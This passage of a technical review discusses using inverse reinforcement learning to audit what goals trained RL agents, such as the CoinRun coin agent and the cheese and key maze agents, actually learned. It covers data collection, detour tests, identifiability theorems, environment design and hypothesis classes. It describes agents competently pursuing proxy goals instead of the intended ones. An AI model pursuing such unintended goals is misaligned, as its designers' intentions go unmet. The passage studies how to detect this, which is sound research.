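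Each training history had only one random seed. The researchers argue that the many similar histories serve the same purpose as multiple seeds. This is reasonable for the averages but not for individual cases, such as the agent that kept its preference for blue diamonds. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, changing only the seed, and exactly one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. A researcher who had trained only that agent could not have known it was unusual.

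The most serious limitation applies to latent policy gradients, which assume that an object's value is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape. A red cross and a blue ring together must then be worth as much as a red ring and a blue cross together. The training reward is 1 for the red cross and 0 for the other three objects, so the method can't return it, whatever the agent does. The table gives a rough idea of how much the assumption worsens the fit. The best additive values for each agent have an error of 0.125, compared with 0.092 when each object has its own score, though separate scores can also fit more of the noise. The Elo scores don't have this restriction, so they are better evidence of what the agents learned.

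### Neither the training reward nor one proxy

Inference can return the training reward, a proxy or something else, and the Elo scores mostly support the third. The inferred values differ from the training reward because they extend to objects that were never rewarded. They also differ from a single proxy such as "crosses", since most agents valued several features to different degrees. Many two-stage agents also kept part of an earlier goal, which isn't a proxy in the usual sense because it was the training reward at the time.

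This "something else" is a successful inference, because the scores predicted choices that the researchers had held out. The mixture therefore describes the agents better than any single goal could. The training goal was often part of the mixture. In a maze with a red cross and an object that is neither red nor a cross, an agent trained on red crosses would usually seem to have learned exactly what its designers intended.

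In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn et al. reached a similar view using a different simple environment. Their agents generally pursued a mixture of possible goals, and it was often impossible to explain why an agent chose a particular one. Dorn et al. suggest that subtle features of the environment determine the choice. If so, fixed values for each goal would leave part of the behaviour unexplained, as they do for the cheese agent.

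### The coin, cheese and key agents

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have run a standard IRL algorithm on the original coin, cheese or key agents. Each of the closest studies either relied on people to supply the candidate goals or used a method that did not produce a reward function.

*CoinRun* compares the coin agent's behaviour with two hand-written rewards, one for the coin and one for going right. As evidence that a modified agent follows the coin reward, it reports that this agent goes back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent stays stuck. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) instead tests intention. If an agent acts in order to get the coin, it should act differently when it is certain to get the coin anyway. The standard agent would not change its behaviour, so by this test it did not intend to get the coin, whereas an agent trained with coins in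 many places did. The test can be applied without knowing the agent's goals, but it covers only one outcome at a time.

Mini and colleagues' statistical model predicts which of two named goals the cheese agent will follow, but it doesn't assign a reward to either. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that the key agent's reward is a mixture of key and chest rewards, but this is a hypothesis. They did not estimate the mixture's weight $\eta$ from behaviour or train an agent on the mixture to see whether it would behave like the original.

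The missing experiment looks feasible. *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning Models via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour, 2022) already uses IRL to explain a trained agent, a model that summarises text. Its method is based on adversarial IRL, which trains a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish recorded behaviour from an imitator's, and derives a reward from the discriminator's output. *Demonstration-efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2020) adapts adversarial IRL to games with randomly generated levels, like the coin agent's. New agents trained on the inferred reward came close to the expert's performance across the full range of levels. The demonstrations in that paper came from experts playing well. To test the diagnostic, a researcher would replace them with recordings of an agent that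 runs past the coin, train a new agent on the inferred reward, and see whether it runs past the coin too.

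## Which behaviour must be collected to expose a proxy goal?

The first step in applying IRL to the coin agent is to decide what to record. Most research on this question assumes a human demonstrator, whose time is expensive. Villin and colleagues give the example of a robotics lab, which can easily change the mass or friction of an object but needs a skilled operator for every demonstration. The owner of a trained agent can instead run it thousands of times, reset it, copy it, place it anywhere in a level, and replay the same episode with and without the coin. Since the amount of data is rarely the constraint, the kind of data matters more.

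### Five kinds of data

The table lists the options, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Data | What it can separate | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trajectories from training levels | Goals that already conflict in some training levels | The coin and the right-hand end, and any mixture of the two |
| Trajectories from distinguishing levels | Goals that call for different behaviour in those levels | How much the agent values each goal |
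| Action probabilities in chosen states | Weak preferences that rarely change the outcome of an episode | Rewards that differ by potential shaping |
| Levels with altered dynamics | Rewards that produce the same policy under the original dynamics | Rewards for things the agent can't influence |
| Choices with a price | How much the agent values an object, measured in steps | Whether it values the object for itself or as a means to something else |

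In the corridor example, training episodes left the odds between "coin" and "right end" unchanged, but a single episode with the coin moved was nearly enough to decide between them. That episode shows only which goal the agent prefers, so the coin might still be worth nothing to the agent, or almost as much as the right end.

Action probabilities contain more detail than observed actions. Someone who only watches an agent has to estimate them by counting, and measuring a 50% rate to within about one percentage point takes roughly 2,500 observations. The network's owner can usually read the exact probabilities from its output after one pass. Suppose the agent steps left with probability 0.10 when the coin is on the left. If that probability falls to 0.04 when the owner deletes the coin, the coin attracts the agent a little, even though the agent runs past it in nearly every episode.

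The next question is which states to query. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose them by *expected information gain*, which is the amount by which an observation should reduce uncertainty about the reward:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(\xi) = \mathbb{E}_{R}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau \mid R,\xi}\big[\log p(\tau \mid R,\xi) - \log p(\tau \mid \xi)\big]$$

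Here $\xi$ is a possible set-up, such as a starting state, and $R$ comes from the current posterior. In the corridor, suppose "coin" and "right end" are equally probable and the agent steps towards its target 90% of the time. Watching one step in a training level then has an expected gain of 0 bits. With the coin in cell 0, one step has an expected gain of 0.53 bits, and full certainty would require 1 bit.

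Querying the states where the agent's behaviour is hardest to predict can fail badly. One of the test grids contained a "jail" square that the agent could never leave. All actions there are equally good whatever the agent's reward, so it chooses at random. An earlier method that looked for unpredictable actions queried only the jail and learned nothing about the reward.

Bajgar and colleagues also compared whole trajectories, which averaged 8.8 steps, with single states. They learned more from a trajectory than from one state, but they learned the most from separately chosen states equal in number to the trajectory's steps. For a person, driving for a minute is easier than labelling dozens of unrelated snapshots, but the snapshots are easier to collect from a neural network.

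### The detour test

If an agent maximises its return and the penalty per step is known, the detours it takes or refuses for an object put bounds on how much it values that object. Suppose the agent's goal is ten steps away and each step carries a penalty of 0.1, as in the mazes of *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. Collecting a ring on the way makes the route 14 steps long. If the agent takes this detour, it accepts an extra penalty of 4 × 0.1 = 0.4, so the ring is worth at least 0.4 to it. If it refuses a detour of six extra steps for the same ring, the ring is worth at most 0.6.

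Real agents are less consistent, and then the test needs more than one price. Suppose the agent treats the detour as a single Boltzmann-rational choice. If the ring has value $v$ and the detour costs $c$, then

$$\log\frac{P(\text{detour})}{P(\text{no detour})} = \beta\,(v - c)$$

Observing one detour length gives one equation with two unknowns, so a frequent detour might mean a valuable ring or a very reliable agent. Two detour lengths are enough to solve for both. If the agent takes a four-step detour 88% of the time and an eight-step detour 12% of the time, the left-hand side is 2 in the first case and −2 in the second, which gives $v = 0.6$ and $\beta = 10$.

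To get the ring, the agent has to give up something it already cares about. A trained agent whose weights no longer change doesn't respond to a reward function, so adding a penalty of 0.4 to the game's code won't affect its behaviour. Requiring extra steps works only if training taught the agent to avoid wasting them. Even then, the test measures how many steps the agent will take for the ring, and converting that number to a reward of 0.4 assumes that the agent learned the step penalty accurately.

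CoinRun has no per-step penalty, so time matters only through the discount factor of 0.999. Delaying a reward of 10 by four steps reduces its discounted value by about 0.04, so a short detour is evidence only that the agent places at least a tiny value on what it detoured to reach.

An agent might also take a detour by accident, which the owner can check by running a copy from the same state with the ring removed. It might instead want the object as a means to something else, as the key agent does when there are still chests to open. To find out whether that agent values keys for themselves, the owner can place it in a level with a key, no chests left, and another goal that fetching the key would delay.

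Refusing a detour is weaker evidence than taking one. An agent that refuses a four-step detour may still value the ring at 0.3, so the auditor should move the ring closer and try again. The agent may also be unable to recognise or reach the ring.

### What several environments can prove

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) gives a procedure for measuring a whole reward function. The demonstrator has an unknown reward between −1 and 1 for each state, and each task adds a known reward to it. The demonstrator can either stay in a state forever or move to a reference state where the reward is 0. If it stays even when the task subtracts 0.5, the state's unknown reward is at least 0.5, and the next task subtracts 0.75, and so on. Each task halves the remaining interval for every state at once, so seven tasks narrow its width from 2 to less than 0.02, however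 many states there are.

The proof assumes that the demonstrator acts optimally, that the reward depends only on the state, and that the observer can choose any task. The observer can't add a reward when the agent is frozen, but Amin and colleagues point out that a slightly more complicated proof works when the observer changes only the environment.

"Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning" also considers an observer who has to accept whatever tasks come along. The observer predicts what the demonstrator will do, and makes a mistake when acting on the prediction would lose more than $\varepsilon$ in value. After each mistake, the observer sees a demonstration. With $d$ unknown rewards, the number of mistakes is at most of order $d^2 \log(d/\varepsilon)$, and no method can guarantee fewer than order $d \log(1/\varepsilon)$. For ten unknown rewards and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the constants in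 the proof allow about 1,065 mistakes. When the observer chooses the tasks, four tasks are enough to find all ten rewards to within 0.1. The two guarantees measure slightly different things, but the gap is a reason for an auditor to build informative levels instead of waiting for them to turn up in deployment.

The other results concern agents that follow the maximum causal entropy model. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, first show how little one environment determines, even if the observer knows the whole policy. For any function $v$ that assigns a number to each state, there is exactly one reward that produces the observed policy and has $v$ as its value function:

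$$R(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[v(s')]$$

With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward has $nk$ numbers, but the policy has only $n(k-1)$ independent ones. The corridor has 121 states and two actions, so the policy leaves 121 of the reward's 242 numbers undetermined.

Behaviour from a second environment gives a second equation for the same reward. Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour in two environments determines the reward up to an added constant if the environments' transition probabilities or discount factors differ in the right way. The observer must know both environments' transition probabilities and discount factors, as well as $\alpha$.

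Their condition is hard to check directly. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace it with an equivalent one that a computer can test before anyone records any behaviour. Let $T^i_a$ be the matrix of transition probabilities for action $a$ in environment $i$. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if

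$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1 T^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2 T^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1 T^1_{a_k} & I-\gamma_2 T^2_{a_k}\end{pmatrix} = 2n-1$$

In one experiment on a grid with 100 squares, the agent's moves failed at random, with a noise level of 0.4 in one environment and 0.2 in the other. This small difference was enough to recover the reward up to a constant.

Rolland and colleagues also prove that no number of environments will identify the reward if some part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of the agent and of everything else. The coin's position is one such part, because it stays the same whatever the agent does. In levels of fixed length, an extra reward for every step in a level with the coin on the left would never affect the agent's choices, so no experiment of this kind could detect it. This ambiguity is harmless as long as the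 agent can't move coins.

Applying these theorems to a trained network is a more serious problem, because they assume that the agent acts optimally for its reward in each environment, even when the dynamics change. A frozen network can't learn to adapt. If the floor becomes slippery and nothing on the screen shows it, the network will act as it did before, and the inference will attribute its mistakes to its reward. Moving the walls of a maze is safer, since the agent can see them and trained on many different layouts. The owner can't change the discount factor after training, and a second agent trained with a different one might learn a different goal.

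### Choosing the next environment

The theorems describe which sets of environments are sufficient, but an auditor also has to pick the next one. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use *Bayesian regret*. Given the current posterior over rewards, they look for the environment $T$ in which even the best compromise policy would lose the most:

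$$\max_{T}\;\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^{*}_{R,T} - V^{\pi}_{R,T}\big]$$

$V^{*}_{R,T}$ is the best return for reward $R$ in environment $T$, and $V^{\pi}_{R,T}$ is the return of policy $\pi$. Suppose "coin" and "right end" are equally probable, reaching the true goal is worth 1, and the agent has time to reach only one end of the corridor. In a training level, walking right is best for both goals, so the regret is 0. With the coin in cell 0, even the best policy loses 0.5 on average across the two goals, so the method would choose that level.

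One test of inverse reinforcement learning used a maze with three goal squares and several strips of lava, where the demonstrator always went to the nearest goal. In a fixed maze, the method found only that goal. (The CliffWorld policies appeared to have a narrower goal than their reward for the same reason.) When the method could move the obstacles, it needed three mazes, with two recorded trajectories in each, to locate all three goals and all the lava. Three randomly generated mazes were not enough, partly because some had no route to a goal.

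Villin and colleagues choose dynamics by information gain instead of regret. Their method first records the agent under each available set of dynamics until its estimate of the reward is reliable. It then picks the dynamics that should reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain and matter for behaviour elsewhere. They prove that the loss under the available dynamics shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ after $n$ rounds, up to logarithmic factors. In their experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives. If the assumed rationality parameter is wrong, the guarantee still holds, with an extra error proportional to how far the agent is from optimal.

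These savings matter less when demonstrations are easy to collect. Computing time can matter more, since one of the two methods by Kleine Buening and colleagues must compute a number of policies that grows with the square of the number of rounds.

### Proxies that nobody has thought of

Both selection rules depend on the candidate rewards. If the candidates are "coin" and "move right", neither rule favours a level for having a permeable wall, since neither candidate involves the wall. The rules can therefore distinguish between the listed goals without showing whether a goal is missing from the list.

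Regret-based level generation works differently, because it uses the training reward, which the designers already know. Abdel Sadek and colleagues define the regret of a policy $\pi$ on a level $\theta$ as its shortfall from the best possible return:

$$G^R(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\theta) - V^R(\pi;\theta)$$

An agent that goes to the corner and ignores the cheese has high regret on levels where the cheese is away from the corner. A program that searches for high-regret levels will therefore tend to find levels that distinguish the two goals, even if the proxy goal isn't specified in advance.

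Some researchers search for levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal and train the agent on them, because such levels, when rare, barely lower its average return in ordinary training. *Minimax regret* training instead uses an adversary to pick the levels with the highest regret, where an agent that follows the proxy can lose its entire return.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy's worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible, its return in deployment is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, for any mixture of the same levels. The policy can see which level it is in, so some policy is optimal on every level and has a worst-case regret of 0. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum loses at most $\varepsilon$ on every level, and therefore on every mixture of them. The guarantee assumes a perfect adversary and a training reward that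 is also correct in unusual levels. With an imperfect adversary, it weakens in proportion to the adversary's shortfall.

The experiments compared two kinds of adversary. The simpler one stores levels and replays those with the highest estimated regret. The other also makes random edits to the stored levels to create similar ones. In the maze with cheese in the corner, ordinary training needed about 10% distinguishing levels to avoid the wrong goal, while all the regret-based methods avoided it at 1%. When a solver supplied the exact best return for each level, agents trained with the editing adversary avoided the wrong goal in all three games at every nonzero share tested, down to 0.001%. When the training levels contained no distinguishing levels, this method worked only if the edits could create them.

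The results were less consistent without a solver, when the researchers estimated the best possible return as the highest return the agent had ever achieved on that level. In the key game, agents rarely open many chests by chance in levels that have few of them, so the estimate was too low and the editing adversary did worse than ordinary training. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, also find that current estimates of regret fail to identify challenging levels. Their alternative estimate works better, especially in large environments.

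An auditor could use the same search on a frozen agent to find levels where its regret is high, record what it does there, and infer a reward from the recordings. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not try this, since their agents were learning during the search. They did something similar on a small scale when they took one maze layout, put the cheese in each of 122 positions, and mapped where a trained agent succeeded.

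Freezing the agent makes the estimation problem worse. If the agent never reaches the cheese on some level, its highest and latest returns there are both 0, so its estimated regret is also 0. The search would then skip the levels it is meant to find. The auditor would need a solver, or a second agent trained to do well on the candidate levels.

The auditor also can't tell from high regret alone why the agent failed. The search will find levels that are too hard for the agent as well as levels where it pursues a different goal, so the auditor still needs a comparison such as agents versus devices to tell them apart. The search will also pick up unlucky episodes, so the auditor should rerun each level before using it. It can only find levels that the generator can produce, so with a CoinRun generator that only moves coins, it would never find a level with a permeable wall.

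### Why not just move the coin?

Inference is unnecessary if the only question is whether to release the agent, because a low return on distinguishing levels is reason enough not to. Once Langosco and colleagues had moved the coin, for example, anyone could see that the agent ran past it.

An agent's low return when the coin moves doesn't predict what it will do next. An agent that learned to move right and one that learned to reach the wall would do equally badly on that test, but they would behave differently at a permeable wall. If an inferred reward captures the agent's goal, it should predict behaviour on levels that weren't used to infer it. The auditor can test this by holding some levels out. The 2026 maze study ran this kind of test, and its scores predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of held-out pairs.

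Predicting the held-out pairs was a fairly easy test, because every object in them also appeared in many of the pairs used for fitting. Holding out a whole type of level would be a harder test. For the coin agent, the auditor could fit a reward to levels with moved coins and use it to predict how the agent behaves at the permeable wall.

A theorem by Rolland and colleagues helps in choosing which levels to hold out. The rewards that fit an agent's behaviour in two environments all lead to optimal behaviour in a third if and only if observing the agent there would not narrow down the reward further. In a windy grid with 400 states, the reward was never identifiable, but after observing four agents under different wind patterns, the researchers could predict the optimal policy under a new pattern.

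On some held-out levels, every reward that fits the observed behaviour leads to the same prediction, so a wrong prediction means that the behavioural model is wrong or that the agent has no stable reward. On other levels, these rewards lead to different predictions, and the agent's behaviour shows which of them to discard.

An audit should also compare the inferred reward with a simpler method, which is to train a network to copy the agent's actions and run the copy on the new levels. Kleine Buening and colleagues ran such a comparison with simulated demonstrators, measuring return on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is the demonstrator. In a continuous maze with new walls, a policy trained on their inferred reward scored 71 and a direct copy scored 22. In a simulated swimming task with altered physics, the copy scored 130 and the policy trained on the inferred reward scored 69.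 An audit would instead need to measure how well each method predicts the agent's actions. If a copy predicts them on new levels as well as the reward does, the reward is useful only as a shorter description of the agent's behaviour.

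## Which rewards must the hypothesis class contain?

Inverse reinforcement learning can only return a reward from its hypothesis class. If the class leaves out the goal the agent learned, it returns the best-fitting reward in the class, sometimes with high confidence.

Suppose the corridor agent's real goal is the right end, the coin is in cell 0, and the agent takes five steps right from cell 5. An auditor considers only two rewards, one for an agent that likes the coin and one for an agent that avoids it. The five steps have probability $0.1^5 = 0.00001$ under the first and $0.9^5 = 0.59$ under the second, so "avoids the coin" is favored by 59,049 to 1. The auditor would wrongly conclude that the agent avoids the coin, when in fact it ignores the coin and moved away only because the coin was on the left.

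Now suppose the class contains "likes the coin" and "acts at random". A random agent takes five steps right with probability $0.5^5 = 0.031$, so the evidence favors "acts at random" by 3,125 to 1. That hypothesis is also false, and an auditor who accepted it would report a capability failure when the agent is competently pursuing the wrong goal.

To expose both errors, the auditor can add a level with the coin in cell 10, where the agent again takes five steps right.

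| Hypothesis | Coin in cell 0 | Coin in cell 10 | Both levels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Likes the coin | 0.00001 | 0.59 | 0.0000059 |
| Avoids the coin | 0.59 | 0.00001 | 0.0000059 |
| Acts at random | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.00098 |
| Wants the right end | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.35 |

"Likes the coin" and "avoids the coin" now tie, although each level alone made one of them look nearly certain. In the other class, "likes the coin" beats "acts at random" by 19 to 1 on the new level, but "acts at random" still leads by 165 to 1 overall. That result is suspect because a random agent would go right on all ten steps only once in 1,024 attempts. The auditor therefore has to check how well the leading hypothesis predicts the behaviour, as well as how far ahead it is. If the class also includes "wants the right end", that reward beats "acts at random" by 357 to 1.

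If an auditor estimates the rationality parameter $\beta$ from the data, the same fault will appear as a value near zero. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) treats a low estimate as a warning sign. In its example, a robot arm carrying a cup learns from human demonstrations using three features: efficient movement, keeping the cup close to the table and keeping it away from a laptop. If the person cares about something else, no weighting of the three explains the demonstration well, and the estimated $\beta$ falls. A clumsy person who cares only about the three features could also produce a low $\beta$. In the corridor, the two cases can be separated by when the apparent mistakes occur, because a clumsy coin-seeker would err in both directions, whereas this agent errs only when the coin is on the left.

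### Four kinds of class

Researchers define hypothesis classes in several ways, and these differ in whether they include the three goals that matter for the coin agent.

| Class | The coin, wherever it lies | The far right cell | Move right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One rewarded cell | No | Yes | Only up to the last cell |
| Weights on listed features | If "touches the coin" is a feature | If "in the last cell" is a feature | If the agent's position is a feature |
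| Neural network over states | If the input shows the agent and the coin | If the input shows where the level ends | If the input shows position or movement |
| A free reward for every action in every state | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If exactly one cell is rewarded, the corridor has 11 candidate rewards. None of them follows the coin, because a reward for cell 0 stays in cell 0 when the coin moves. This can produce a false alarm about a well-trained agent. Suppose the agent's goal is the coin, and it takes five steps left in one level and five steps right in the other. Rewards for cell 0 and cell 10 each give this behaviour a probability of 0.0000059, while acting at random makes it 165 times more likely. Langosco and colleagues avoided this problem in their gridworld test by adding the true goal square to the candidates. A reward for moving right can't be distinguished from a reward for cell 10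 until the wall becomes permeable.

With listed features, the reward is a weighted sum, for example

$$R = w_1\,[\text{touches the coin}] + w_2\,[\text{in the last cell}] + w_3\,(\text{cell number})$$

This class includes all three goals and mixtures of them, such as a strong preference for moving right combined with a weak interest in the coin. It leaves out anything the auditor did not think to list. Distances, for example, are easy to forget, and the cheese agent's choices depended on them.

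A neural network can represent nearly any function of its input, so the rewards it can represent are limited mainly by what the input contains. A single screen image may not show which way the agent is moving. The coin experiment in *CoinRun* therefore used the two most recent images, with a bar across the top whose shade of grey encoded the agent's action. The disadvantage of a network is that someone has to run it on many states to find out whether it rewards the coin, the wall or something else.

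The most direct way to express "move right" is a reward of +1 for pressing right. A reward that depends only on the action can't express either of the other goals. If the reward can also depend on the state, the class includes rewards for all three goals, along with every other function of state and action. In the corridor, each such reward has 242 free parameters.

All four classes assume that the reward does not depend on what happened earlier in the episode. This assumption fails for an agent that wants to visit the right end and then go back for the coin, which steps right from cell 7 at first and left from the same cell later. Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, infer *reward machines* from behaviour, which keep track of the agent's stage in a task and give different rewards at each stage. Adding reward machines to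 the hypothesis class also makes it easier to fit behaviour that has no goal behind it, because there are more candidates.

### A class that fits every policy

The largest of these classes is the least informative. Take any policy $\pi$ and reward each action with the logarithm of its own probability:

$$R(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

Under the maximum causal entropy model with the same $\alpha$, this reward reproduces $\pi$ exactly. The soft value of every state is $\alpha \log \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = \alpha \log 1 = 0$, so the agent's choices depend only on immediate rewards. This reward is the formula by Cao and colleagues with the value function set to zero. For $\alpha = 1$, the corridor agent gets −0.11 for each step right and −2.30 for each step left.

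The same method works for a policy that walks in circles, gets stuck or moves at random, so a perfect fit from this class is no evidence that the agent has a goal. The formula also makes no prediction for states where the auditor has not observed the policy, such as one with the coin in cell 0.

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* makes a similar point about its own method, which describes each agent with a few hidden variables. The method keeps the number small because with enough variables, such as all of the network's weights, it could fit any behaviour.

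If we assume only that the agent takes optimal actions, a reward of zero everywhere, like any constant reward, fits every policy. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) therefore describes the aim of IRL as finding a reward for which the expert's behaviour is uniquely optimal, which rules out the zero reward. Under the Boltzmann-rational model, a zero reward predicts random choices, so it is worth keeping in the hypothesis class as a comparison.

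### Making the class smaller

The usual remedies are to exclude actions from the reward, prefer simple rewards, and test the result on held-out levels, but each has drawbacks.

**Excluding actions.** Adversarial IRL in its usual form learns two functions, a reward $g$ and a shaping term $h$, which combine as

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s,a) + \gamma\,h(s') - h(s)$$

The shaping term is meant to absorb potential shaping. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states that this works when the true reward and $g$ both depend only on the state, in which case the method can recover the true reward up to a constant. The auditor can't check this condition because the agent's reward is unknown. A state-only class also excludes any goal that concerns how the agent acts, such as avoiding jumps.

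In small environments, excluding rewards that depend on actions may not narrow the class much. Suppose the coin stays in one place, the corridor has a wall at each end, and episodes don't end early. A maximum-causal-entropy agent's preference for right over left then depends only on the difference in soft value between the two neighbouring cells. Since we can set these values freely by choosing a reward for each cell, we can match any ten of the agent's eleven action probabilities exactly.

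**Preferring simple rewards.** A prior that favours simple rewards rules out the 242-number explanation when a single number is enough. But how simple a reward is depends on the language used to describe it. "Touches the coin" and "in the last cell" are equally simple in a list of features, but describing the coin in pixels requires a detector for a small round object.

A neural network's own bias towards simplicity might also favour the proxy. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, an online post, compares two goals that fit the CoinRun training levels, "pick up the coin and go to the end" and "go to the end". It offers a guess, and reports no experiment, that the second goal constrains fewer of the network's parameters. More settings of the network would then produce that goal, and training would be more likely to find one of them. One reply suggests that the order in which a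 network learns things may matter more.

A simplicity prior can also hide weak preferences. Suppose that adding a second feature to the reward lowers its prior probability by a factor of 1,024, and that the agent steps left 10% of the time when there is no coin and 12% of the time when the coin is on the left. Each step then provides only about 0.002 nats of evidence that the agent weakly prefers the coin, so it takes about 3,300 steps to overcome the prior. That many steps would be hard to collect from a human demonstrator but easy for the agent's owner to collect from the agent.

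**Testing on held-out levels** exposes "avoids the coin", because that reward assigns a probability of only 0.00001 to the behaviour in the coin-on-the-right level. The test works only if the held-out levels differ from the others in a way that matters, since more levels with the coin on the left would all confirm the false answer. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that designers can use distinguishing levels once they find them, for example in a simulator or a learned model of the environment. They acknowledge that their approach may need different assumptions if every level available before deployment is non-distinguishing. An auditor in that position could not run a useful held-out test either.

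### Where do the candidates come from?

In the corridor, the correct reward was easy to add because we already knew it. Armstrong (2021), in *$100/$50 rewards for good references*, asked for a method that doesn't depend on such knowledge. Using CoinRun as his example, he asked for a neural network design that produces both the coin reward and the move-right reward from the game data alone. He excluded Bayesian methods that start from a list of rewards and IRL with listed features that include the coin and the right-hand side. These exclusions rule out most of the inference methods in this field.

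None of the replies identified a method that had done this. In one reply, Oliver Daniels pointed to a system that trains several reward models on human preferences and asks for more feedback when they disagree. He doubted that these models would include both goals, because the two rewards make the same predictions in the training levels. Measuring differences inside the networks might work better. Armstrong offered Daniels the $100 prize for the best reference and gave the $50 prize for the fastest good one to the writer Gwern, who had suggested work on automatically generated training environments.

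*Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) describes a similar method for ordinary classification. It trains a network with several outputs, called heads, which must all fit the labelled training data but disagree on unlabelled data from the new setting. A few further labels then determine which head to keep. In the corridor, the coin is in cell 10 in every labelled state and in cell 0 in every unlabelled one. There, one head could reward the agent for being in cell 10 ("right end") and the other for being in cell 0 ("coin"). Disagreement alone doesn't guarantee this, since one head could reward the agent in both cells and the other in neither.

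Armstrong and four coauthors published their own answer in 2023, using *CoinRun*. They trained on standard levels with reward labels, then recorded the first 50 steps of play in each of 50 levels with moved coins, without reward information. Their algorithm, ACE, produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person could choose between them by looking at one image for each. After further training on the chosen reward, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of new levels, compared with 59.13% for a standard agent. An agent that maximised the average of the two rewards, with no human choice, got it in 65.42%.

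This comes close to what Armstrong had asked for. ACE is proprietary, though, so other researchers can't examine how it found the two rewards. It also needs recordings from levels where the coin has moved. It produced only two candidates, so it did not list "reach the wall" and "move right" as separate rewards.

ACE infers rewards from reward labels and not from an agent's behaviour, so it is not IRL. This could be an advantage for an audit, because the designers of a trained agent have millions of reward labels, while people who use IRL to learn from humans have none. The designers could use the labels to generate candidate rewards that fit the training levels, then choose between them using the agent's behaviour on levels where the coin has been moved. *CoinRun* did not take the second step.

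*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) also uses averaging. It takes the centre of the set of rewards that fit the behaviour instead of picking one of them. This is reasonable for deciding what a new agent should do. It is less useful for diagnosis, because the auditor wants to know whether the agent is pursuing the coin or the right end, and the average of the two rewards doesn't show which.

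A language model can also propose candidate rewards. In *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025), a model receives states from expert play and from random play, with no description of the task, and writes reward functions as short Python programs. The method scores each program by how well it separates the two kinds of state, then shows the model the states it misclassified and prompts it for a better version. On 20 tasks in BabyAI, a set of small grid worlds, eight expert recordings per task were enough to produce programs that separated the states perfectly, including in recordings that the model had not received.

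A perfect separation did not always produce a good agent. On a new task that required opening a matching door, agents trained on the inferred reward succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 79% for agents trained on the true reward.

Readable programs would suit an audit, since an auditor could easily recognise "if the agent is in the last column" as a proxy. But in CoinRun's training levels, a program that checks for the coin and one that checks for the end wall would separate the states equally well. The method returns only the best-scoring program, so an auditor would have to keep all the programs that tie for the best score. The language model could also favour the intended goal for reasons unrelated to the agent, since its training text probably describes many games in which players collect coins.

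### Rewards from pixels

The programs in GRACE read a table of object types and colours. Sapora and colleagues say that code handles raw images poorly and that neural networks do better. The coin agent sees only pixels, so an auditor who wants a reward that takes the same input would probably need a network.

Tucker, Gleave and Russell (2018) adapted adversarial IRL to images in *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games*. A standard Atari input has 28,224 numbers, compared with 376 for a demanding simulated robot. With eight expert recordings, their method came close to expert level in Catcher, a simple game with a paddle and falling blocks. In the racing game Enduro, it learned to accelerate and stay on the road but not to avoid other cars, and scored far below the expert's 400 points.

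Tucker and colleagues also tried compressing each image before passing it to the reward network. Standard compression methods often erased small objects such as a ball, so they designed a different compressor to avoid this. Erasing the coin would remove "get the coin" from the hypothesis class without anyone noticing.

Later results are better but still fall short of expert play. *Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping* (2024) reports scores of 323 in Space Invaders and 14,400 in BattleZone. The expert scored 445.5 and 22,300 in the same games, and the 2018 baseline scored 148 and 1,200.

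A reward network can also learn a proxy. *Distance-rank Aware Sequential Reward Learning for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations* (2023) found that reward models for Atari games often focused mainly on the on-screen score, so the researchers masked those pixels. A similar problem could arise in the key game, because the screen displays the agent's inventory. A network that rewards a full inventory display could fit the recordings well, and an auditor might wrongly attribute that goal to the agent.

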